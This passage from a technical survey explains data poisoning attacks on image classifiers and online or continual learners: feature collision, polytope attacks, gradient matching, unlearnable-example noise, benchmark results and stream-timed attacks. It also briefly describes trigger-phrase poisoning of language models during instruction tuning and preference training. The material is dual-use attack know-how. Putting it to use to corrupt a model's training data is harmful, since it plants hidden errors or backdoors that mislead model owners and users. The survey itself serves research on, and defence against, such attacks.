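A classifier network can be split into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which divides the space of those numbers into classes. Feature collision exploits this division. Write $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$. The attacker starts with a base image $b$ from the class that the target $t$ should end up in, and solves

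$$p = \arg\min_x\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

The first term moves the features of the poison $p$ onto the target's. The second keeps $p$ looking like the base image, so a human gives it the base image's label. When the victim retrains the final layer, the decision boundary has to shift to put the poison on the side of its label. The target usually ends up on that side too, because its features are almost the same.

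Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. The victim kept a pretrained feature extractor frozen and trained only the final layer, for 100 epochs. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets with one poisoned image per target, and average test accuracy dropped by 0.2 percentage points. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch. But the task favoured the attacker because the final layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit the poison wherever it was placed.

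When the victim trained all its layers, a single poison failed. The early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, which removed the flaw in the extractor that the attack relied on. The target's features stayed where they were, and the final boundary barely moved. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues overlaid a copy of the target at 30% opacity on each of 50 different base images. The network could no longer separate all of them from the target, and the attack worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. In this test, the victim still started from pretrained parameters and trained for only ten more epochs at a very low learning rate.

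Feature collision also fails easily when the attacker doesn't know the extractor, because two images that coincide in one network's features may lie far apart in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relax the requirement. Their poisons surround the target in feature space and need not touch it. The attacker looks for $k$ poisons and non-negative weights $c_j$ that sum to 1 and make the following as small as possible:

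$$\frac{\big\|f(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j f(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f(t)\|^2}$$

If the difference reaches zero, the target lies inside the convex polytope whose corners are the poisons. Any linear classifier that labels all the poisons correctly must then give the target the same label, because the target's score is a weighted average of theirs. If two poisons score 2 and 1 for "dog", a target halfway between them scores 1.5. To prepare for an unknown victim, the attacker sums the difference over several surrogate extractors, with a separate set of weights for each. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% when poisoning 1% of the training set without access to the victim.

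Bullseye Polytope, a later version by Aghakhani and colleagues, aims to put the target at the centre of the polytope, where small differences between extractors matter less. It is also much faster. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed 100 seconds for each Bullseye attack and more than an hour for the original polytope method on the same hardware.

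All of these methods position the poisons in feature space before the victim trains, so they work best when training barely changes the feature extractor. Geiping and colleagues substituted these methods' objectives into their own algorithm and tested them on victims trained from scratch. On ResNet-18, the Bullseye objective succeeded 3.75% of the time and feature collision 1.25%, compared with 90% for gradient matching. On a six-layer network with a looser bound, however, Bullseye reached 79% and feature collision 53%. These attacks are much less reliable when the extractor changes during training, but how much less depends on the network.

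### Noise that makes data unlearnable

Gradient matching gives the victim a misleading gradient. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, try to leave it with almost no gradient. They have a sympathetic user in mind: someone who wants to post photographs online without companies training face-recognition models on them. The method adds noise that makes each image easy to fit for the wrong reason:

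$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

Huang, Ma and colleagues call this problem bilevel, but both levels minimise the same loss. The data owner can therefore alternate between a few ordinary training steps on a surrogate model and a few steps on the noise, without computing a Hessian or unrolling the training. A network trained on the resulting data gets its loss close to zero by relying on the noise, so it learns little about the pictures and does badly on clean test images, which lack the noise.

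Adding noise with $\epsilon = 8$ to every CIFAR-10 training image reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from about 95% to 20%. When only 80% of the images had noise, accuracy was still 86.85%. A network trained on just the remaining 20% of clean images reached 84.30%, so the treated images added almost nothing but did no harm. The noise therefore protects the treated data well but does little damage to a victim who also has clean data. It can still prevent a network from learning a whole class. When the owner treated every bird image, the network failed to recognise birds but did about as well as before on the other classes.

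Class-wide noise, which is the same for all images of a class, can come from a different dataset. Noise made on ImageNet reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to around 10% by the end of training, but the networks still learned something useful in the first epoch. At least in this weaker form, the noise therefore needs some training time before networks rely on it instead of the real image content.

A victim can recover much of the accuracy through adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to maximise the loss. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that a network trained this way reached 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with slightly stronger noise. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) uses noise that minimises the loss after such perturbations, which adds a third level to the optimisation.

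### Success depends on the test

The success rates above come from experiments with different networks, limits on image changes and training schedules. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, examined how much these differences matter. They first recreated the original experiments for four attacks: feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoors that hide the trigger from anyone inspecting the training data. The clean-label backdoor distorts images to make their normal content harder for the network to use, then adds a small patch as the trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor makes the features of poisoned images collide with those of images with the patch. The attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time in these recreations.

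Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

- **Data augmentation.** When the victim randomly cropped and flipped its training images, feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and convex polytope from 88% to 19%.
- **The network.** The hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to as low as 18% on ResNet-18. On networks the attacker had not seen, it and both feature-space attacks stayed below 20%.
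- **The target photograph.** Flipping the target image horizontally reduced feature collision to 7%. An attacker who wants a real car to go unnoticed cannot count on the camera taking the expected picture.
- **The size of the perturbation.** Some of the supposedly clean poisons were visibly distorted, and every attack got weaker under a bound of $\epsilon = 8$.

They also found that the percentage of data poisoned is a poor measure of the attacker's budget. With the percentage fixed at 1%, success rates still changed with the size of the dataset, in no consistent direction.

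Their benchmark gives each attack the same random targets and the same bound, $\epsilon = 8$. The victim either freezes a feature extractor and trains a final layer for 40 epochs, or trains from scratch, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The poisoning budget for CIFAR-10 is 1% in both settings. TinyImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes. The table shows success rates in per cent, where "known" means that the attacker has the victim's own extractor.

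| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen, known | CIFAR-10, frozen, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen, known | TinyImageNet, frozen, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26.0 | – | – | 32.0 |
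| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Attacks work much better when the attacker knows the feature extractor. Bullseye's success rate drops from 85% to 8.5% when the extractor is unknown, and no attack exceeds 11% in that case. When models are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, only gradient matching does real harm. Bullseye's 44% in the last column comes from only 25 trials, too few to say that it beats gradient matching there.

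Gradient matching scores 26%, far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues first reported. They got a similar average of 30% when they ran it on this benchmark (45% on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11). So part of the drop comes from averaging over networks that differ from the surrogate, and the tighter bound probably explains much of the rest. They raised the average to 41% by using a mixture of six surrogates that covered all three architectures.

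Averages over random targets can also hide wide variation in success. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, with each of the nine other classes as the wrong label, at a 1% budget. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked on every victim for 59% of the image-label pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

To predict which test images are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and counted how often each image received its correct label over all epochs. Gradient matching succeeded on 47% of attempts for the 50 planes classified most consistently and 94% for the 50 classified least consistently. A clean model may already have given some of the second group the attacker's label. Across all ten classes, this happened in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations, and the paper mentions removing these only for a later analysis.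 The score is a rougher guide outside the extremes, since its correlation with success was only −0.14 among 200 randomly chosen planes. It also did not predict success reliably on TinyImageNet.

The gap between consistent and inconsistent images widens at smaller budgets. For dogs, which are easy to attack, success with a 1% budget was above 96% for both groups. With a 0.1% budget, it was 26% for consistent images and 66% for inconsistent ones. The average success rate, or a higher one, is therefore the relevant figure for an attacker who can choose among many targets, but an attacker who needs a particular image misclassified may face much worse odds.

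Researchers have been slow to adopt common standards for evaluating poisoning attacks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still describes evaluation as fragmented and calls for shared datasets and metrics. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two attacks under one protocol but leaves clean-label and optimisation-based poisoning to future work.

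### What each family needs

The table below sets these methods beside the bilevel attacks. The last column matters most for a learner that sees its data in sequence.

| Family | What the attacker must know | What the attacker optimises | What it assumes about the victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The target input, for a targeted error; in every case, control over some labels | Nothing, or the choice of labels to flip | The victim trains long enough to fit the wrong labels, and nobody corrects them |
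| Bilevel, implicit gradient | The training data or a similar sample, and the model or a surrogate | The attacker's loss at the victim's minimum | Training converges, and the Hessian at the minimum is invertible |
| Bilevel, unrolling | The same, plus a good idea of the training procedure | The attacker's loss after a number of simulated steps | The victim's steps resemble the simulated ones |
| Gradient matching | The target, the images to alter and a trained surrogate | The angle between the poison's gradient and the attacker's | Many gradient steps on the poison, with the gradients aligned for most of them |
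| Feature collision and polytopes | The target, and the victim's feature extractor or close surrogates | Distances between features | The extractor barely moves, and the final layer fits the poison |
| Clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors | A surrogate; also control over the input at test time | Image changes that make the victim rely on the trigger | Enough training to link the trigger to a label |
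| Error-minimising noise | The images to alter and a surrogate | The training loss on the altered images, which it lowers | Little or no clean data for the affected classes, and no adversarial training |

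## What batch attacks assume and a stream does not provide

A batch attacker computes poison for a fairly predictable training run, but training on a stream is harder to predict. How much this matters depends on whether the victim takes a single step on each example or trains at length on each task before moving to data the attacker may never have seen.

### A running mean

Suppose a learner estimates the average of a series of numbers. It starts at $w = 0$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on the loss $\tfrac12(w - z)^2$ for each number $z$:

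$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(w - z) = 0.9\,w + 0.1\,z$$

Suppose a stream contains 95 clean points at 0 and five poisoned points at 2. A batch learner that minimises the loss over all 100 points ends at their average, so the poison shifts it by 0.1. A sequential learner that starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way toward each point in a single pass ends at $2(1 - 0.9^5) = 0.82$ if the poison comes last. If the poison comes first, the learner reaches 0.82 after five points, but the 95 clean points then bring it down to $0.82 \times 0.9^{95}$, or about 0.00004.

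The step size determines whether the order of the data or the number of passes matters more. The table shows the final estimate for two step sizes.

| Step size | One pass, poison first | One pass, poison last | One pass, random order (average) | 40 shuffled passes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 | 0.098 |

With large steps, the order is decisive and extra passes add nothing on average. With small steps, the order hardly matters, but a single pass has only a tenth of the effect of 40 passes.

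A neural network can lose earlier changes to its parameters quickly in some directions and slowly in others. If the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, a step of size $\eta$ keeps a fraction $1 - \eta h$ of any earlier change in that direction. The running mean has $h = 1$. With $h = 0.01$ and the same step size of 0.1, 91% of the change would remain after 95 clean points.

With $h = 0$, the change caused by the poison does not decay. Suppose the learner keeps separate averages for two sensors, A and B. The five poisoned readings come from B, and the 95 clean readings that follow come from A. B's average stays at 0.82 however many readings from A follow. Similarly, in linear regression, later examples can't change the parameters in any direction perpendicular to all of their inputs. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, would still erode the change.

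Later clean training can weaken poison from any of the batch families, because none of them is designed for a long period in which the victim no longer trains on the poison. An attacker who has to act early would want to change parts of the model that later data barely affects but that still influence its predictions on test inputs. The parts used for a task whose data never returns might meet both conditions.

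The best position for the poison also depends on how the step size changes over time. If the running-mean learner uses a step of $1/t$ for the $t$-th point, it computes the exact average and order does not matter. With $0.5/t$, the earliest points count most. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found a similar pattern for linear classifiers. Attacks aimed only at the final classifier mostly changed points near the end of the stream if the step size was constant or shrank slowly, and points near the beginning if it shrank quickly.

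### One update instead of many

The same paper comes closest to a controlled test of a batch attack on a stream. Wang and Chaudhuri used the support-vector-machine attack of Biggio and colleagues to generate poisoned points without regard to order, then put them at random positions in a stream of 400 examples. A logistic-regression classifier learned from the stream in a single pass. Wang and Chaudhuri ran this test on four datasets, including spam and two pairs of MNIST-style image classes. The batch attack did less damage than the best of their three attacks designed for streams.

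That comparison does not isolate the effect of a single pass. The stream attackers knew every example and its position in advance, and they could choose or exploit the positions of their poison. Wang and Chaudhuri also did not test the same poison on a learner that made many passes. A short search found no experiment that does this with gradient matching or any other unmodified batch attack on a neural network.

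Victims that stopped training early provide some indirect evidence. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports poisoning Tk-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, with mislabelled training examples that contained the trigger phrase "James Bond". The poison was 21.4% effective after two epochs and 92.8% effective after ten. Stopping at two epochs lowered ordinary accuracy by only 4.5%. The paper attributes the slow start to poisoned examples being outliers, which take longer to learn. Training for ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate also reduced the effectiveness, to 29.9%. Similarly, the small-step learner in the table needs many passes before the poison takes full effect.

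In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) studied poison that covers a whole image dataset. One of the strongest methods, which uses perturbations that maximise the training loss, was seven times less effective when training stopped at epoch 8. Poisons that networks learned faster also did more damage. A stream attacker might therefore benefit from optimising for speed of learning.

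More training on poisoned data doesn't always make an attack much more effective. *PoisonBench* (2024) trained the language model Yi-1.5-9b on poisoned preference data for one to five epochs. The attack, meant to make the model mention Tesla or Trump more often, generally worked better with more epochs, but the increase stayed below 10% and did not grow steadily. Yi-1.5-9b showed little or no response to the attack after one epoch, so this is a weak test of how repeated exposure affects poison that works.

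Label flipping, gradient matching, clean-label backdoors and error-minimising noise probably lose strength when the victim sees each example only once, because they rely on the victim training long enough to learn from the poison. Feature collision may lose less when the feature extractor is frozen. In the dog-and-fish experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, most of the decision boundary's rotation happened in the first epoch.

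The implicit gradient is not valid for a one-pass learner, because the learner may not be at a minimum. Unrolling still works in principle, since the attacker can differentiate through the single pass in the order the examples arrive.

### Gradients that go stale

A poisoned point at 2 raises the running mean when the current estimate is 0 and lowers it when the estimate is 3. If an attacker chose the point expecting an estimate near 0, but the estimate is 3 when the point arrives, the point moves the mean in the wrong direction. Similarly, the gradient of a poisoned image in a neural network depends on the parameters when the image arrives, which may be quite different from those the attacker used to compute the gradient.

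This affects gradient matching and unrolling most directly. It also affects feature collision and polytope attacks, because training on other tasks can move the features that the poison relies on. Batch attackers face a milder version of the problem, which MetaPoison addresses with staggered surrogates. Liu and Ditzler do something similar for continual learners by alternating between updating the poison and training on it, so that the poison suits more than one set of parameters.

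*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) gives a rough idea of how much knowing the model can help. It looked for the smallest group of poisoned images that was enough for an attack to succeed. That group made up only 8% of the poisoned images when the victim trained from scratch, compared with about 90% in transfer learning, where the victim builds on a pretrained network. The paper attributes the low share to the difficulty of matching a very high-dimensional gradient with small image changes. The attacks also differed (gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope), so we can't attribute the whole difference to stale gradients.

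### Harming a task after the victim has moved on

Kang and colleagues designed their attack on generative replay to make a victim forget the current task once it starts the next one. They argue that back-propagation cannot optimise poison for this purpose because task $t+1$ has not arrived while the victim is learning task $t$, so the attacker lacks both the context and the objective. They reject gradient matching for a similar reason, since it requires the attacker to know its target in advance.

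We can check this by writing down the attacker's problem:

$$\max_{\tilde D_t}\; L_t(\theta_{t+1}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{Train}\big(\theta_t(\tilde D_t),\; D_{t+1} \cup S(\tilde D_t)\big)$$

Here $\tilde D_t$ is the poisoned data for the current task, $L_t$ is the loss on clean data from that task, and $S$ is the set of replayed examples. The attacker has data to measure $L_t$ and can approximate $\theta_t$ and $S$ by training surrogates. But the attacker lacks $D_{t+1}$, the next task's data, and therefore does not know the parameters at which to evaluate the loss.

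Kang and colleagues are right that the exact gradient is unavailable, but the attacker could substitute another dataset for $D_{t+1}$, simulate the next stage of training and differentiate through that. Batch attackers make a similar substitution when they train surrogates from random starting parameters. The substitution is harder to justify for a future task, because an attacker usually knows how networks are initialised but may have no idea what the victim will learn next.

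Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that sampling future data can work when the stream draws from a fixed distribution. They treat poisoning as an optimal-control problem. At each step, the attacker uses the data seen so far to sample a possible future and plans a sequence of poisoned points against it. The attacker uses only the first point, then plans again when the next example arrives. One sampled future per step was enough in their experiments.

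They also bound how much the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution. If the estimated distribution $\hat P$ and the true one $P$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the extra cost to the attacker is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \text{where } \|\hat P - P\|_1 \le \varepsilon$$

$C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost in one step, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight. The total cost cannot exceed $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon < (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 0.11 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Two tasks with no images in common have $\varepsilon = 2$, the largest possible value. Past data therefore gives no guarantee about the next task on split MNIST, where each task brings new digits.

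A substitute task might still work well enough in practice, but Kang and colleagues report no test of one. Their own attack uses gradients to train a trigger-generating network, together with a surrogate classifier, on objectives that the attacker can compute during the current task.

Their argument applies to bilevel attacks and gradient matching when the poison has to arrive before the training that causes the harm, but not when the attacker wants to damage a task the victim has already learned. For example, Liu and Ditzler poison the fourth and fifth tasks in a sequence to make the victim forget the first, and their attacker has data from the first task.

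Attackers can also be effective when they must commit to their poison before seeing the rest of the stream. A batch attacker commits before training too, but knows more about the clean data that will accompany the poison. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) compared attackers who know the whole incoming stream with greedy attackers, who choose each step without planning for later ones, and found that properly calibrated greedy attacks could be just as effective. Committing early is probably much harder when the next task is unfamiliar than when the data keeps coming from the same source.

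### A different training objective

Bilevel attacks need a reasonable model of the loss the victim minimises. Regularisation and replay both change that loss, and the attacker may not know by how much.

Take EWC, which pulls each parameter towards its old value, and consider a single parameter. Suppose the current task's loss has curvature 1 around a minimum at $b$, while the penalty has curvature 9 around the old value $a$. The victim ends up at

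$$\theta^* = \frac{1\cdot b + 9\cdot a}{1+9} = 0.1\,b + 0.9\,a$$

Poison that moves $b$ by 1 therefore moves the parameter by only 0.1. An attacker who ignores the penalty overestimates the effect by a factor of ten. The penalty is strongest on the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, so attacks meant to make the victim forget those tasks meet the most resistance.

The EWC penalty can also preserve the effect of poisoning. If an earlier poisoned task had already moved $a$ by 1, 0.9 of that change would remain after training on the current task.

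Replay weakens new poison by giving the current task less weight. In the version that Liu and Ditzler attack, the current data normally receives a weight of $1/\tau$ when the victim learns task $\tau$, and replayed data receives the rest. If poisoned examples have a similar loss to other examples, poison that makes up 5% of the current data on the fifth task contributes about 1% of the total training loss.

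Gradient matching is also affected, because the penalty and the replayed examples add their own gradients to those of the poison. Liu and Ditzler leave both out when they derive their attack from a single gradient step. To keep the attack general, they also assume that the attacker cannot access the importance values that EWC stores or the model that generates replayed examples. The derivation therefore does not account for the victim's defences against forgetting.

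### Keeping the current task's accuracy normal

The owner of a model that learns from a stream can test it repeatedly and stop training when something looks wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore require their attack to leave accuracy on the current task unchanged, because a drop would raise suspicion while the owner still had that task's data. Forgetting becomes visible only later, when the data may be gone.

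Simple label flipping failed this requirement. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels on split MNIST, accuracy on the current task was below 20% from the second task onwards, compared with about 100% without an attack. Indiscriminate bilevel attacks and error-minimising noise have the same weakness because they are meant to reduce accuracy immediately. Targeted attacks and backdoors fit better because they leave most predictions unchanged.

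This obstacle exists only if the owner has clean test data and checks the model against it often enough. An attacker who can do all the damage in one update may not need to stay hidden for long.

### What the attacker gains from a stream

An attacker who controls timing can succeed with fewer poisoned updates. To bring the running mean within 0.2 of the attacker's value of 2, they would have to add 855 poisoned points to the batch learner's 95 clean ones. For the learner with a step size of 0.1, 22 poisoned points at the end of the stream bring its estimate equally close, and another 22 bring it within 0.02.

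Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) prove a similar result for logistic regression in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. If the only defence is a limit on the size of the inputs, an attacker who adds points at the end of the stream can bring the model within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen target. The number of points needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. If the attacker cannot choose the labels, however, the attack can remain fast or become impossible, depending on which inputs receive which label.

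An attacker may also be able to adapt to the current model. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, contrast this with batch poisoning, where the attacker prepares all the poison beforehand and the victim trains on it in random order. In their experiments, one poisoned batch reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.38% to 72.07% in a single update.

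The attacker then used 1,000 updates to make the network vulnerable while keeping its accuracy roughly normal. A single update on an unaltered batch then reduced accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. The attacker could poison every image during the preparation, but these images made up less than 5% of all the training examples the network had processed, because it had already trained for 40 clean epochs. The attack was white-box, so its advantage depends on access to the current parameters as well as on timing.

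Small tasks give attackers another opening, because a single supplier may control all of a task's data. This is useful for error-minimising noise, which does little harm when the victim also has clean data. If the task introduces new classes, the victim may have no clean examples of them. The attack would still show up in the current task's accuracy, so the attacker would risk detection.

### Forgetting as an implicit attack

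A continual learner also tends to damage its earlier knowledge even without poison. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe training on a new task as an implicit adversarial attack on the old one. They mean that ordinary updates, without being designed to, move the parameters in the directions that hurt the old task most.

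Let $H_1$ be the Hessian of the old task's loss, $d$ the number of parameters and $\Delta\theta$ the change made by training on the new task. If the old task's loss was at a minimum, the increase in that loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_1 \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H_1)}{d}$$

The factor $\alpha$ averages 1 for steps in random directions and is larger for steps along directions in which the old loss curves sharply. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and the old loss has curvature 1,000 in one direction and none in the others. On average, a random step of length 1 has a thousandth of its squared length in the sharp direction and raises the loss by 0.5. A step of the same length with a tenth of its squared length in that direction raises the loss by 50, so $\alpha = 100$.

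Peng and colleagues found even stronger alignment in real networks. Nearly 10% of the new-task update lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, which made forgetting roughly 1,000 times worse than with a random update of the same size. The alignment appeared in several kinds of image network. It also appeared when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of text, so similarity between the tasks can't fully explain it.

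The proposed explanation is that training on the old task leaves weight matrices that act mainly in a few directions. Because the old task's sharp directions and the new task's gradients both depend on these matrices, both end up in the same small part of parameter space. The effect requires at least two layers and grows with depth. The proof covers only deep linear networks, two tasks and the first step of training on the second task.

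Methods that project updates away from directions important to earlier tasks reduced $\alpha$ from about 1,000 to about 100. An attacker could try to steer the updates back towards the sharp directions, which might take much less poison than causing the damage from scratch. Peng and colleagues did not test this. The alignment could also hinder an attacker whose backdoor must survive later tasks, if the backdoor depends on the directions that new training disrupts.

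## Attacking an online learner that sees each example once

When a learner takes only one step on each example, an attacker gets a single update from each poisoned point, but may be able to choose when that update happens and see its effect before preparing the next point. Kang and colleagues found earlier attacks on such learners unsuitable for continual learning because Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker must know the future of the stream, and the attacker of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard relies on a data distribution that never changes. Both objections describe the papers correctly, but the second matters much more.

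### The final model, or every model along the way

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two uses of an online learner. In the semi-online setting, someone trains a classifier in one pass over a stream and then deploys the result, so only the final weights $w_T$ matter. In the fully online setting, the classifier makes predictions while it learns, as a tool that forecasts share prices would, and the attacker wants it to do badly throughout. If $f(w)$ is the error rate of a classifier with weights $w$, the two objectives are

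$$\max\; f(w_T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$$

The attacker may change at most $K$ of the $T$ examples, and the coordinates of each changed input must stay between −1 and 1. This rules out trivial attacks with enormous inputs. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, the starting weights and every example in the stream, in order.

To improve a poisoned input $x_i$, the attacker needs to know how changing it affects the final model. The change first alters the weights right after step $i$, and every later update then passes on part of that alteration:

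$$\frac{\partial f(w_T)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_T}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{i+1}H_{i+1})\,\frac{\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on example $t$. This is the unrolled gradient from the bilevel attacks, taken over the victim's entire run. A poisoned example contributes only one term here, whereas in batch training it contributes a term at every step that uses it. The attacker can work backward from the end of the stream, multiplying by one bracketed factor at a time, so computing the gradients for all $T$ positions takes about $Td^2$ operations for $d$ features, or about a million for 400 examples with 50 features.

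The error rate changes in jumps as predictions flip, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute. The usual logistic loss has local maxima at classifiers that always predict the same class. Wang and Chaudhuri avoid these maxima by flipping the labels of the validation examples and making the model fit the flipped labels as well as possible.

This learner makes the same update on $(x, y)$ as on $(-x, -y)$, so moving an input far enough has the same effect as flipping its label. So the attack is not clean-label, even though the attacker doesn't change the training labels.

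There are too many ways to pick $K$ positions out of $T$ to try them all, so Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts. The Incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example has the largest gradient, until it has changed $K$ of them. It is slow and can get stuck in local optima. The Interval attack slides a window of $K$ consecutive examples along the stream, optimises the examples in each window together, and keeps the best window. The Teach-and-Reinforce attack places a share $\alpha$ of its changes at the start, to teach the model something false, and spaces the rest evenly to stop the model from unlearning it.

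The victim, a logistic-regression classifier, had already trained on separate data before it saw the 400-example stream. Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on two-dimensional points from a mixture of Gaussians, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam. They compressed the images to 50 features. The attacks were highly effective on everything except the Gaussian points. A likely reason is that an input with 50 features between −1 and 1 can be five times as long as one with two features, so it can change the weights more.

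The Incremental and Interval attacks did best in the semi-online setting, and Teach-and-Reinforce did best in the fully online one. The table shows where the Interval attack placed its changes and the value of $\alpha$ most often selected for Teach-and-Reinforce. In the fast schedule, $\lambda$ is the strength of the victim's regularisation.

| Step size | Interval, semi-online | Interval, fully online | $\alpha$, semi-online | $\alpha$, fully online |
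|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start | 0 | 0.25 on images, 0.75 on the others |
| Slow decay, $\eta_0/\sqrt{t}$ | End | Start | 0 | 0 on images, 0.75 on the others |
| Fast decay, $\eta_0/(\lambda t)$ | Start | Start | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Poisoning early helps the attacker in the fully online setting because it changes every later model, even if little of the change remains at the end. All three attacks did more damage when the step size decayed fast, and the semi-online setting was easier to attack overall. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that in both cases the model depends too heavily on a few examples. They suggest using an average of recent weights instead, but did not test this.

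These attacks were large by batch standards. When Wang and Chaudhuri recorded the Interval attack's positions, they let it change 40 of the 400 examples for images, 80 for spam and 160 for the Gaussian points.

Kang and colleagues' objection applies because the brackets in the gradient depend on examples that have not yet arrived. *Attacks on Online Learners*, by Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, also makes this objection and adds that full knowledge of the stream turns the online problem into an offline one. That seems right, since this is a batch attack on a dataset whose order the attacker knows.

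But the attacker needs less foresight at some positions in the stream than at others. The gradient for the last example contains no brackets, so the attacker only needs the current weights. With constant or slowly decaying step sizes, the best semi-online positions are near the end, where the attacker mainly needs to know when training will stop. With fast decay, the best positions are at the start, when almost the whole stream is still to come.

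### Planning without seeing the future

Zhang and colleagues remove the need for foresight. Their attacker watches the stream, alters each example as it arrives and passes it on to the victim. They treat this as a stochastic optimal-control problem, which has four parts:

- The state is $s_t = (\theta_t, z_t)$, the victim's current parameters and the clean example that has just arrived.
- The action is $a_t$, the example that the attacker hands over in place of $z_t$.
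- The dynamics are the victim's update, $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$, followed by a new clean example $z_{t+1}$ drawn from a fixed distribution $P$.
- The cost is $g = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$. The first term is high when the model is far from what the attacker wants, and the second grows with the size of the alteration.

The attacker minimises the expected total cost, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The first term of the cost can measure the distance to a model the attacker has chosen, reward distance from a good model, or measure the loss on particular examples. Unlike Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, this one may alter every example but incurs a penalty for each alteration according to its size.

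The solution to a control problem is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. This is the main difference from batch poisoning, in which the attacker prepares a fixed set of poisoned examples. A policy lets the attacker respond to how the victim has actually changed, so the gradients do not become outdated.

Because the attacker does not know $P$, Zhang and colleagues use model predictive control, a standard engineering method for acting under uncertainty. As described earlier, the attacker plans against a sampled future, uses only the first planned example and then plans again. For each plan, the attacker searches for the sequence of altered examples that minimizes the attack objective, summed over a set number of steps, and simulates the victim's update after each example.

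This search still uses the bilevel method, in which the attacker optimises through simulated training steps. MetaPoison simulates two steps from surrogate parameters, while the attacker here simulates up to 100 steps from the victim's real parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also tried deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning method that trains a network to choose the altered example directly. DDPG needs no formula for the victim's update, so they describe it as suitable for black-box attacks. But the network takes the victim's current parameters as input, so the attacker still has to see them.

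In a small experiment, the victim tries to find the centres of two clusters, at −1 and +1, and the attacker wants it to settle on −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for a greedy attacker that considered only the immediate cost, 1,265 for model predictive control and 1,267 for DDPG. A clairvoyant attacker that knew the whole stream reached 1,256, less than 1% better than model predictive control. The successful attackers made large, high-cost alterations early on, then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place.

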